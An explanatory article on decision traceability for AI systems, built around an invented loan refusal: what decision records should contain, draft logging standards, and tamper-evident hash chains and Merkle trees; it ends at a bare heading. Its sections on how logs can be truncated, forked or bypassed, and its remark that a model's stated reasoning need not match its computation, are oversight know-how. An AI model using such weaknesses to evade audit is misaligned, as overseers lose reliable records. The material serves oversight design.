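# Decision traceability for reviewers of AI systems: what must be logged and shown

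## What a reviewer needs to know about an AI decision

Decision traceability is the ability to establish, for one output of an AI system, what went in, which system produced it, the system's confidence in it, what drove the result and what people did with it. The term "traceability" comes from engineering, where its meaning is narrower. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software development standard, uses it for the links between items such as a requirement and the test that verifies it. Writers on AI mostly use it to mean reconstructing how an output came about. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to work out which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the outcome to the people responsible.

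A reviewer checks an AI output before it takes effect, while the system runs, or afterwards. The reviewer is usually a person but can be a second AI system. The outputs come from different kinds of systems. A scoring model takes named inputs, such as income or length of employment, and computes a number. A language model takes text and produces text. An agent carries out a task over many steps by calling tools (a search engine, a database, a payment service) and acting on other systems, so one request can produce many small outputs.

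### An invented loan case

The running example is an invented case. A lender uses a scoring model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default (fail to repay). It estimates one applicant's risk at 23%, which is above the lender's 20% threshold for refusal. The file also contains a letter from the applicant's bank, which a language model has summarised. An employee must now confirm or overturn the refusal.

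The case contains two AI outputs, the score and the summary, and either can be wrong without the other. The score might rest on an out-of-date income figure. The summary might omit the one sentence in the letter that explains a missed payment, and an employee who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. TechTarget, a trade publication on business software, describes the same problem in hiring, where a person takes the final step but starts from material that the software selected and shortened.

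It is unclear which event in this case is "the decision". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) cites the *SCHUFA* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can already count as an automated decision. Responsibility may also be divided. If the lender bought its scoring model, EU law calls the seller the provider, because it develops the AI system or has it developed and markets it, and calls the lender the deployer, because it uses the system. They may each hold evidence that the other lacks.

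### Three moments of review

The employee in the loan case acts before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux call this person a gate, because the process yields no decision without the person's contribution. The employee has to decide only whether this refusal is right for this applicant. The process waits for the answer, so the time limit comes from the organisation, through the length of the queue and the targets that managers set. That limit can be severe. In a hiring example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists the large number of applicants and the short time for each as reasons why a reviewer may miss an unsound AI evaluation. A gate guarantees very little by itself, because someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them (rubber-stamping) still counts as one.

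A person who watches a running system is in a different position, which Baum and Laux compare to a switch. The system produces its outputs by default, and the watcher can step in. At the lender, this might be an analyst who sees refusals double in an afternoon and has to decide whether to intervene before the outputs take effect. The analyst is usually watching many cases and knows little about any one of them. The time available depends on the system. The air-traffic tools that Gaube and colleagues describe predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which gives people time to think. A car's emergency braking acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, so, as Baum and Laux observe, people can only set the trigger thresholds in advance.

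The investigator reviews the decision later, after a complaint, an accident or at the end of the month, when the applicant already has the refusal letter. The investigator must establish what happened, judge whether it was wrong, and decide whether the lender should reopen the case or change the system. This may take days or weeks. Gaube and colleagues give weekly or monthly reviews as examples, with extra ones after incidents, but they give no figure for the time per case. Evidence is scarcer than time, because an approving employee can ask for a missing bank letter, while an investigator a year later depends on what somebody chose to keep.

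Baum and Laux distinguish these moments by whether a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Elapsed time is a poor way to tell them apart. If two lenders both check the day's refusals that evening, the one that holds its letters until the check can still stop a wrong refusal, but the one that posted them at noon and is now reading the log can't.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each action as "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. This holds for most of an agent's steps, but it seems too strong if it means that no action can wait for a person, since the same work recommends individual approval for actions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. For the other kinds of review, it concludes that whoever monitors the agent needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely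 unusual ones, and whoever reviews its overall performance needs a record of its actions, not just its predictions.

### Five questions for the decision record

The decision record is everything an organisation stores about one output. Much of it comes from a log, the time-ordered entries that a system writes automatically as it runs. An audit trail is a set of logs that somebody has linked and protected so that an outsider can rely on them to reconstruct events. The record should let a reader answer five questions.

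A reviewer needs to know what information the model received. For the score, this is the applicant's figures as they reached the model, which may differ from those on the application form. For the summary, it is the letter and the instructions to the language model. The reviewer also needs the provenance of each item, meaning where it came from and how it was processed before the model used it. A wrong income figure could come from the applicant, a typing error or a faulty conversion of weekly pay into monthly pay, and each calls for a different remedy.

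A reviewer needs to know which version of the system made the decision. Organisations retrain and replace their models, so "the credit model" may refer to several different programs over a year. Without the version, nobody can replay the decision by running the recorded inputs through that version again to see whether it returns the same output.

A reviewer needs to know what the system produced and how confident it was. Confidence is a number or phrase stating how likely an output is to be right. Calibration is agreement between that stated confidence and the share of outputs that turn out to be correct. In the loan case, the 23% is a forecast about the applicant and does not show how far off that forecast might be. The employee would want to know this too, because the refusal line is only three points away. The summary may come with no statement of confidence at all.

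*What drove it?* A driver is an input, source or internal step that made a difference to the output. Attribution methods assign shares of an output to its possible drivers. The resulting explanations vary in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output.

A reviewer needs to know what people did after the AI's decision. The employee may confirm the refusal, overturn it, or send the case to someone else. If the log records only "confirmed", the reviewer can't tell what was on the screen at the time, whether the employee opened the bank letter, or whether this was a case of overreliance. Overreliance is when someone accepts a wrong AI output that they would have judged better alone.

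*Human-controllable AI* (2025) has a shorter list. It asks that decision logs document the input data, the algorithm version and any human interventions, which covers the first, second and fifth questions. TechTarget's list for a "decision trail" is wider and includes the uncertainty the system displayed and what the reviewer saw. Much research has instead concentrated on explaining the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh object in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that problems with a decision often begin outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in bad assumptions about its use. For example, analysing the 23% would not reveal that the lender had set its refusal line carelessly.

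Keeping everything doesn't solve the problem either. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process opaque, whether by intent or because nobody considered what readers need. An employee with a queue of cases and an investigator with a month to work can use the same record, but they need different views of it.

### "What happened" and "why"

Suppose the lender keeps a flawless record of the application, the model version, the 23% and the employee's confirmation. An investigator can use it to show that a certain income figure went into the model, but not that the figure affected the output. The

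 log covers only the run that took place, so somebody would have to test what the model would have computed from a different figure. The result of that test depends partly on which alternative figures they try.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar division. Transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the output means to its user. (NIST is currently revising the framework.) Keeping these questions separate is useful in practice because the evidence for them differs in strength. Engineers can largely secure a record of what happened by having the system write log entries as it runs and protecting them from later changes, but with current methods they can only partly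 show why the system reached its decision.

Language models make this division less clear because they can produce text that looks like both kinds of evidence. Many write out steps before or alongside an answer, which is called stated reasoning or chain of thought. A stored copy of this text is sound evidence that the model produced those words, but not necessarily that they describe what produced the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems, notes that visible traces of planning, tool use and self-checking need not reflect a model's actual computation.

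A reviewer who asks why a decision was made may also want the institution's reasons, which are separate from the workings of the model. Asked why it refused the loan, the lender could answer that its policy is to refuse above 20% and that the employee saw no ground for an exception. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) deals with such reasons and applies a timing rule from US administrative law to decision records generally. US courts judge a public agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons given later. Brandes argues that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation. On that view, a short note that the employee types while confirming the refusal is worth more than a careful memorandum written the week after the complaint.

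Even a note written on time can be false, and software won't catch it. Brandes took three made-up records and produced 164 variants with one defect each. An automatic format check rejected every variant that lacked a required field, but no others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule and route of challenge were all blank. A false record passed all four of Brandes's checks. Because the records and defects were artificial, the experiment gives no error rate for real records. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues, in which some respondents described co-workers adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. Engineering can therefore improve the entries a system writes about itself more than the reasons people type in.

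### Layers of oversight

Several people with different jobs may rely on the same log. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is a framework for dividing the oversight work among them. In it, Gaube and colleagues treat human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor an AI system and to intervene when its risks require it. They judge its success by whether harms become rarer or less severe. They separate the task layer (the job itself, with its AI system, users and rules) from the oversight around it, which they split into at least three layers.

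- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, which the overseer can halt, modify or override before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks across many outputs, and its remedies are to retrain or redesign the system or to change the work around it.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

The loan employee seems to belong in the first of these, but that is open to dispute. Baum and Laux, who also co-wrote the framework, argue that an overseer is by definition not a necessary link in the decision. The refusal cannot go ahead without the employee, so by that definition the employee is part of the process that needs overseeing. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but say the roles then conflict. One of their remedies is an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, who would need a record of both the employee's actions and the model's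 output.

Air traffic control is the framework's most detailed case for logging. AI tools predict the paths of aircraft, warn of conflicts and recommend ways to resolve them. Controllers monitor these outputs continuously and may accept a recommendation, change it, override it or check it with a pilot. For the systemic layer, Gaube and colleagues propose logging the intermediate computations as well as the final prediction, so that domain experts can trace why a prediction was accurate or not. These computations include the aircraft's performance, the wind estimates and the calculations for waypoints (the fixed positions that mark out a route). Unalterable logs and tools for replaying incidents would support the experts, and compliance staff would use them to look for breaches. The case is a filled-in template, and Gaube and colleagues do not report a deployed system or a test of whether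 experts find errors faster with such logs.

The idea is still plausible, and it makes the division between what happened and why less sharp. If a log holds only the inputs and the predicted path, an engineer can see that the path was wrong. If it also holds the wind estimate, she can compare that with the measured wind and may find where the error entered, so the log records part of why the path was wrong. This works only if the intermediate step is a named quantity that can be compared with an independent measurement. The language model that summarised the bank letter also performs an enormous number of intermediate computations, but they have no such labels.

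## What the decision record should contain

Answering the five questions takes more than five fields, and different programs usually record the evidence. At the lender, the machine-learning software would log the model's run, a rules engine would log the comparison with the 20% threshold, and the case-management program would log the employee's click. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. Solozobov compared more than 25 logging formats and found none that covers the model, the rules, the links between systems and the human oversight in one record. Solozobov therefore proposes a schema, a fixed list of fields with rules about which ones an organisation must fill in. The schema is a useful checklist for the fields below, although it has gaps.

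### Identifiers and times

Each decision needs an identifier that every program involved copies into its own entries. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by applicant and approximate time, across programs that may use different formats and delete their logs on different dates. The loan case needs three identifiers, because the score, the summary and the employee's decision are separate events. If the record links them, someone who later finds a fault in the summary can easily find the decision that relied on it.

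The record should include the time of each event so that reviewers can tell what order they happened in. An employee who opened the bank letter two minutes before confirming the refusal may have read it, but one who first opened it afterwards can't have used it. Solozobov's schema also gives each event a sequence number, which settles the order within one system. The order of events across two systems can still be unclear if their clocks are badly set.

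### Inputs and where they came from

Suppose the applicant reported pay of €640 a week. The correct monthly figure is 640 × 52 ÷ 12, or about €2,773. The lender's conversion program multiplies by four instead, so the model receives €2,560. If the record holds only the application form, a reviewer sees the correct income and cannot tell that the model used a wrong one.

The record must hold the values that entered the model after all preprocessing (the cleaning, conversion and calculation that turn raw data into inputs), because these can differ from the information available to the system. Databases change, so if a lender's log only points to an applicant's account, an investigator who follows the pointer a year later finds the balance at that time instead of the one the model used. Software may also pass on only part of what it has. Suppose the second page of a bank's letter explains the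 applicant's missed payment, but the lender's program passes only the first page to the language model. An investigator who finds the whole letter on file would blame the model for an omission that the program caused.

A decision record can accurately show the inputs a system used even when those inputs were wrong. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that would score 0.85 for fraud risk on current data but scores 0.62 on stale data, so it falls below the threshold for review and goes through. The resulting record is complete and looks exactly like the record of a harmless payment. A refused loan applicant can at least complain, but nobody has a reason to look at this payment again.

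Provenance lets a reader check an input against its source. The record should name the system or document each value came from, the version or date of that source, and the programs that changed the value. Without these entries, a reader could see that €2,560 doesn't match the form, but not why. It also helps to record which source the organisation treats as authoritative, because sources can conflict. TechTarget describes a customer account that looks active in one system while another system holds a compliance block on it.

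To protect privacy, Solozobov recommends storing personal inputs as hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Anyone who has an applicant's original income figure can recompute its hash and check that it matches the stored one. But an investigator who has only the hash cannot see that the income is wrong, so the lender needs to keep the readable values under restricted access for decisions that people may contest.

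### Versions

For the score, the record should identify the versions of the model, the conversion program and the rule that contains the threshold. For the summary, it should identify the version of the language model and include its settings and the full text of its instructions (the prompt). If the lender rents the language model, the provider may change the model without changing the product name, so the record should include the most exact identifier the provider offers.

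Language models also choose their words partly at random. Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that an agent's record should include this randomness. Otherwise, someone who changes one step and reruns the rest can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of new random choices.

Version numbers make a replay possible and also show how far an error spread. If version 3.2 of the converter introduced the faulty pay conversion, the lender can list every application that version processed. Without the version number, it would have to recheck every application. Solozobov's schema covers models, rules and policies, and adds a hash of the system's configuration, but it has no named field for a prompt, so an organisation that uses language models would have to add one.

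### Output, threshold and action

A log entry of "refused" combines the model's score, the lender's threshold and an employee's action. The decision record should list each one separately. Solozobov gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72, passes because the review threshold is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it too low, or the threshold may have been too high for that kind of payment. An investigator needs both numbers and the reasons for choosing the threshold.

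The record should contain the raw output, before any rounding. If a risk of 20.4% appears on screen as 20%, a refusal would look like a breach of the lender's rule. Stored scores also let the lender calculate how many refused applications would have been approved at a threshold of 25%. For the summary, the raw output is the full text the model generated, before any software or employee edited it.

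### Confidence and explanation

The record should label each confidence figure with what it measures and the date its calibration was last checked. Solozobov's schema has a field for that date. If the system supplied no confidence figure, the record should state this, because a blank could also mean that the logging failed.

The record should include each explanation's result, the method that produced it, the method's version and settings, and the time of calculation. Attribution methods can rank the factors behind the same output differently, so "income was the main factor" in a loan decision is weak evidence until a reader knows which method produced it and what the method compared the applicant with. The time shows whether the lender's employee could have used the explanation when making the decision, which would be impossible if the lender generated it after the applicant complained.

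Solozobov's schema records every rule that a rule-based system evaluated. For a machine-learning model, it records the model's identifier, a hash of the inputs, the prediction and the confidence, but has no field for an attribution. Solozobov accepts this limit and describes the record for such models as evidence of the authority under which the model operated, not of its internal reasoning.

### What the reviewer saw, did and gave as a reason

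The record should identify the reviewer and their role, the information on the screen, the documents the reviewer opened, the action they took, how long it took and the reason they gave. If the screen contents are missing, an investigator may assume that the reviewer had all the information in the file. The lender can store the version of the screen layout and the values that filled it instead of saving an image of each screen.

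Identifying the reviewer can be hard. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that installed Langfuse, an open-source logging tool for language-model applications. The work took about 32 person-hours over two working days, and afterwards the team could trace the inputs and outputs of its model calls. However, the logs showed only the customer organisation, not the individual who checked a result. Recording the individual would have required changes to both the login and logging systems, and might have raised privacy objections.

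### A sample record for the refused loan

All entries in this table are invented. The last column shows what an ordinary application log might hold, based on TechTarget's account of a conventional audit trail, which records what happened, when, who or what did it, and whether it was approved and completed.

| Field | Entry in the decision record | Ordinary application log |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Score S-4821; summary T-4821; employee's decision D-4821, linked to both | Application number |
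| Times, 3 March 2026 | Score 10:42:07; summary 10:42:19; case opened 10:51:02; refusal confirmed 10:51:50 | Most of these |
| Inputs to the score | Monthly income €2,560; 14 months in current job; one missed payment in the past year | Missing |
| Provenance of the income | Application form, €640 a week; pay converter 3.2 | Missing |
| Input to the summary | Page 1 of the bank's two-page letter; prompt version 12 | Missing |
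| Versions | Credit model 5.1; language model and its exact release; settings file 8; refusal rule 7 | Missing |
| Raw outputs | Default risk 23.1%; full text of the summary | Perhaps the score |
| Threshold and proposed action | Refuse above 20%; proposal: refuse | "Refused" |
| Confidence | Score: estimated range 17% to 30%, calibration last checked in January 2026. Summary: none supplied | Missing |
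| Explanation | The missed payment and the income added most to the risk; attribution method 2.0, compared with the average approved applicant; calculated at 10:42:08 | Missing |
| Shown to the employee | 23%, the 20% threshold and the summary; no range or explanation | Missing |
| Employee's action | Employee 117, credit officer; letter not opened; refusal confirmed after 48 seconds | "Confirmed by user 117" |
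| Reason given | "Above threshold, no grounds for an exception" | Missing |

An investigator can find several leads in the decision record within a few minutes. The monthly income is too low for the weekly pay beside it, the language model received only half a letter, and the employee took less than a minute and never opened the original. These leads don't prove that the refusal was wrong, because the estimated risk might exceed 20% even with an income of €2,773. Somebody would have to run the model again with that income to find out.

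The ordinary log contains no answer to three of the five questions: what information the model received, which version made the decision and what drove the score. It only partly records what the system produced, because it may include the 23% but lacks the threshold and any measure of confidence. It also only partly records what people did, because it shows that user 117 confirmed the refusal but not what information that person had.

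Logs that organisations keep for compliance can have some of the same gaps. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), an AI tool that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, checks logs for a system identifier, a time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator, risk flags and a link to the system version. A log could have all of these and still omit the threshold, the confidence and the drivers. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more broadly that a record can meet the literal terms of a logging duty and still fail to support oversight if it doesn't label what its entries mean and how they relate. An entry reading "0.231" is of little use to a reader who doesn't know that it is a probability of default, or which refusal it led to.

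### The logging standard ISO/IEC 24970

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), issued by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reproduces the draft that went to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026, so the final text may differ. The draft set out what logging must make possible, but it prescribed no fixed schema and left most of the choice of fields to the organisation.

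Clause 5 outlines logging and the uses of logs, and sets the general requirements. A log entry can consist of a time, a source, an event type code, the data and a severity level. Logging must let a reader trace connections between entries where this is feasible and needed to manage risk. The provider's technical documentation must justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and specify how the system handles failures such as full log memory.

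Clause 6 covers the design of the logging system and makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to detect and record. It recommends a timestamp on every entry, and the timestamp must be accurate enough for the type of event.

Clause 7 lists the events that trigger a log entry. During operation, these include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and the outcomes of those requests. Automated monitoring also triggers an entry when it detects unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain or model drift (a gradual loss of fit between a model and the data it receives). Human oversight is another trigger. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, describes this oversight as interventions by users or operators.

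Clause 8 separates required from recommended information. According to VDE, it covers error codes, messages, severity and impact, and error handling through retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. It also covers times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This information seems better suited to diagnosing breakdowns than to reviewing the refused loan, where the pay converter reported no error and the model returned a number as usual. The applicant's request and its outcome could each trigger an entry, but whether either entry included the €2,560 or the threshold would depend largely on how the lender had assessed its risks.

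Under Clause 9, organisations need long-term storage and secure backups only for logs that they must keep for legal or regulatory purposes. They also need rules for who may read, write or delete entries. An outside party may have access only if it has the necessary permissions and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion.

Annex A of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), a draft from the German standards institute DIN, contains a sample information model. The draft's contents list shows that the model is a table of event models. The annex is informative, so an organisation may adapt or ignore it. Two lenders could therefore both follow the draft and keep quite different fields, which would make their records hard for a regulator to compare.

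### The European draft EN 18229-1

A European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to connect this technical work to the AI Act, whose Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the international standard's content becomes a requirement of the European one. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which ISO supplies the technical specification and the European bodies fit it to the regulation.

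The European draft defines traceability narrowly. In the context of Article 12, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Credit model 5.1 could meet both conditions on the day it scored a loan applicant with the wrong income. The draft defines an event more broadly, to include an expected change that does not occur. A lender that expects its employees to open original documents could therefore log an employee's failure to open the bank letter as an event.

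Neither standard was final in autumn 2026. Smith reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage and that EN 18229-1 had gone to enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page still listed the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, listed EN 18229-1 as under development. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards supporting the AI Act available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), but catalogue entries for the drafts now give publication dates of 30 May 2027 for EN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must still review a standard after publication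 before compliance with it can create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

### Two research proposals

With no fixed schema in the standard, researchers have proposed their own. Solozobov's has six groups of fields:

- decision context, which holds the inputs, their sources and the system's configuration
- decision logic, which holds the rules or model used and the output
- decision boundary, which holds the links to other systems that supplied or received a decision
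- decision quality indicators, such as confidence and the completeness of the data
- a human override record
- temporal metadata, which includes times and protection against later changes

The schema covers software in more detail than people. Solozobov requires every record to state whether a human overrode the output and, if so, to give the original output, the new output, the time, the person and the reason. If the employee confirms the refusal, the override field is "false", and the schema then forbids the two outputs and the override time. An employee who studied the bank letter for ten minutes could therefore leave the same entry as one who confirmed the refusal immediately. The lender could avoid this by logging the confirmation as a separate human decision, for which the schema requires a person and a reason, but there would still be no field for what was on the screen.

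*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from this weakness in current logging. It argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between person and machine, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercises, and that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss them. It calls this the interaction-trace gap. Its proposed schema records transfers of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, repair episodes, grounding signals and the owner of the final decision. (In research on conversation, grounding means establishing that both sides understand the same thing, and repair means correcting a misunderstanding.)

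In the loan case, authority passes from the software to the employee at 10:51:02, and the employee's confirmation is an oversight checkpoint. Comparing declared and observed roles could reveal the most. If the lender's policy describes the score as advice but employees confirm 99 refusals in 100, the score may in practice determine the decision. No single record can show this, and the high confirmation rate might instead mean that the model is usually right. Someone has to interpret many cases together, which makes this field harder to automate than a model version.

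No field test has shown whether either proposal helps reviewers. Solozobov compared the schema with existing formats and used published benchmarks to estimate whether tamper-evident logging could handle its larger records at production speeds. Solozobov also rated how many of the six groups different kinds of system fill without extra instrumentation: five for fixed rules, three for models combined with rules, one for a machine-learning model with human review, and none for systems of several cooperating agents.

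These ratings are Solozobov's own judgments, and one of them uses a term differently from the schema. In the schema, "decision boundary" refers to links between systems, but the rating for machine-learning models uses it to mean the dividing line a model has learned between outcomes. Solozobov acknowledges that the framework's generalisability is untested. The interaction-trace paper illustrates its schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot. These examples show how the fields might apply, but not whether the fields would help a reviewer catch more errors.

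### Choosing what to log by risk

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging adds complexity and cost, can slow an AI system and can increase its footprint. Each stored letter or income figure is also personal data that the lender must protect. Model versions, prompts and thresholds rarely change, so the lender can store each one once and put a short reference to it in every record. Full documents and screen contents take more space and reveal more about people.

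Solozobov proposes three tiers of record. The lightweight tier contains little beyond an identifier, the type of decision and logic, the output, the override answer and the time data. It omits the inputs and the model version, so it lacks most of what a reviewer needs to know. The sampled tier adds the decision's context, with shortened entries on logic and quality. The full tier fills all six groups. Organisations would choose a tier based on the decision's risk and the number of decisions they process. A loan refusal seems to belong in the full tier.

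Solozobov suggests using the lightweight tier for all events and the sampled tier for those that exceed a threshold. Under that rule, the fraudulent payment that scored 0.62 on stale data would get only the lightweight record, because the error that hid the fraud also made the case look unimportant. It is safer to choose the tier by what is at stake in that type of decision, regardless of the model's score, and to keep full records for a random sample of the remaining cases.

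The European draft from CEN-CENELEC has providers set the level of traceability by examining the possible harm, including whether it is irreversible. That level can change. The international draft allows more frequent logging during a cyberattack and acknowledges that developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is running. The lender might start recording screen contents after repeated complaints about unread letters. That would help with later cases, but the applicant refused on 3 March would still depend on what the lender chose to log that day.

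## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and repeatable

An investigator who opens the lender's record a year later also depends on nobody having changed it. The lender has a motive to change it, because raising the recorded income from €2,560 to €2,773 would hide the faulty pay conversion. Access rules and write-once storage make such an edit harder, but the lender usually controls both. A tamper-evident log instead uses cryptography to make any edit detectable. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove the dates of documents, and to Schneier and Kelsey, who used it to protect logs on computers an attacker might take over.

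### Hash chains

A hash works as a fingerprint of the data, because the hash function always gives the same code for the same data and a completely different one after even a tiny change. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(entry i, h(i−1))

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The table shows this for three entries from the loan case, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer).

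| Entry | Fingerprint stored on 3 March | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score, with the income edited from €2,560 to €2,773 | 7c1e | d05b |
| 2. Summary of the bank letter | b920 | 93ac |
| 3. Employee's confirmation | 41fa | e6d7 |

An investigator who recomputes the first fingerprint gets d05b but finds 7c1e in the log, which shows that something has changed. A more careful editor would overwrite 7c1e with d05b, but entry 2 would then fail the check because its stored fingerprint was computed from 7c1e. Recomputing the fingerprint in entry 2 makes entry 3 fail. An editor who recomputes all three leaves no visible fault in the chain, and a computer can do this in a moment because the hash function is public. The chain therefore protects the record only if someone else holds a copy of 41fa that was made before the edit and that the editor cannot alter.

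*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes an append-only log built as a hash chain in an ordinary text file. The software adds one line per event and never rewrites earlier lines. Each line holds an identifier, a time, the details of the event, its own hash and the previous line's hash. A verification program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. Human approvals go into the same file as technical events, so inserting a backdated approval between two old entries would break the chain.

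The paper claims that an auditor who recomputes the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. This claim is too strong for a chain alone, because if someone cuts off the last ten entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain. The paper also suggests stronger versions, in which each writer signs its entries or an outside service timestamps them.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a chain by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed every reordering, but only nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the changes to the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. It also exposed none of the ten forks, in which someone produces a second, internally consistent version of the log. Comparing the forks with fingerprints published earlier exposed all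 of them. The result for edits somewhat overstates the chain's protection, since it can only apply to an attacker who leaves the later fingerprints unchanged. Recomputing them in effect creates a fork, which the chain alone does not expose.

Hash chains add very little time. *Audit Trails* claims "modest overhead" without giving a measurement, but other prototypes have been measured. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took a median of 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22 microseconds per event, or about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. The systems and computers differ, so the figures don't show which design is faster. Both delays are far shorter than a call to a language model, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

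### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a chain means recomputing every fingerprint from that entry to one the checker already trusts. This is awkward if a court wants one applicant's record from a log of a million. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. As Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint, the tree head, remains. Changing any record changes the tree head.

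Suppose the log has eight entries, and the investigator holds entry 3 and a trusted copy of the tree head. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the lender supplies three hashes:

- the fingerprint of entry 4, which the investigator combines with that of entry 3
- the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, which gives the investigator the fingerprint of entries 1 to 4
- the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8, which gives the investigator the tree head

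If the result matches the trusted copy, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form when the lender computed the head. The investigator can check this without seeing any other applicant's record. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. According to *Right to History* (2026), this method protects billions of the certificates that identify websites.

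A lender could still keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to the applicant. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore require a logger to prove that an entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. These proofs help only if auditors ask for them and compare the tree heads they received.

Somebody also has to keep the tree heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues think chains with write-once storage are enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be the cheapest and simplest choice if the parties agree on an auditor in advance. They reserve public blockchains for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that recording a fingerprint after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top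 of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Wherever the lender publishes the tree heads, it can still rewrite everything logged since the last one. If it publishes one each midnight, it has about 13 hours to alter the refusal of 10:51.

### False and missing entries

None of this shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The log in the loan case preserves an income of €2,560 that was wrong from the start. If an employee falsely enters "letter read", the chain protects the false statement as well as it would a true one. Crosby and Wallach promise to protect only events that occurred before the logger became dishonest, and an outsider may not know when that was.

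It also does not show that the log is complete. An auditor can check only the entries that reached the log, although *Mandato* (2026), which proposes signed permissions and chained logs for AI agents, claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity" without trusting the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. An action that bypasses the recording software leaves no trace, and their checks can expose a missing batch but not an event that somebody kept out of a batch.

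An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with a source that the logging software doesn't control. If the lender posted 412 refusal letters in March and the log contains 409 refusals, three records are missing. For an agent, the source could be a separate program that intercepts its actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest special hardware that certifies which version of the recording software is running, so that an operator can't quietly switch it off, but they leave this to future work.

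### Replaying the score

Replaying a decision is routine when the scoring model is fixed. The lender loads credit model 5.1, enters the recorded income, length of employment and missed payment, and should get 23.1% again. The lender needs the model file and the same version of the software that ran it, because another version may round differently.

A replay repeats mistakes as reliably as correct results. If the lender starts the replay from the application form, converter 3.2 will make the same error and the score will match. The match confirms that the record is accurate, but not that the refusal was right.

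### Why language models give different answers

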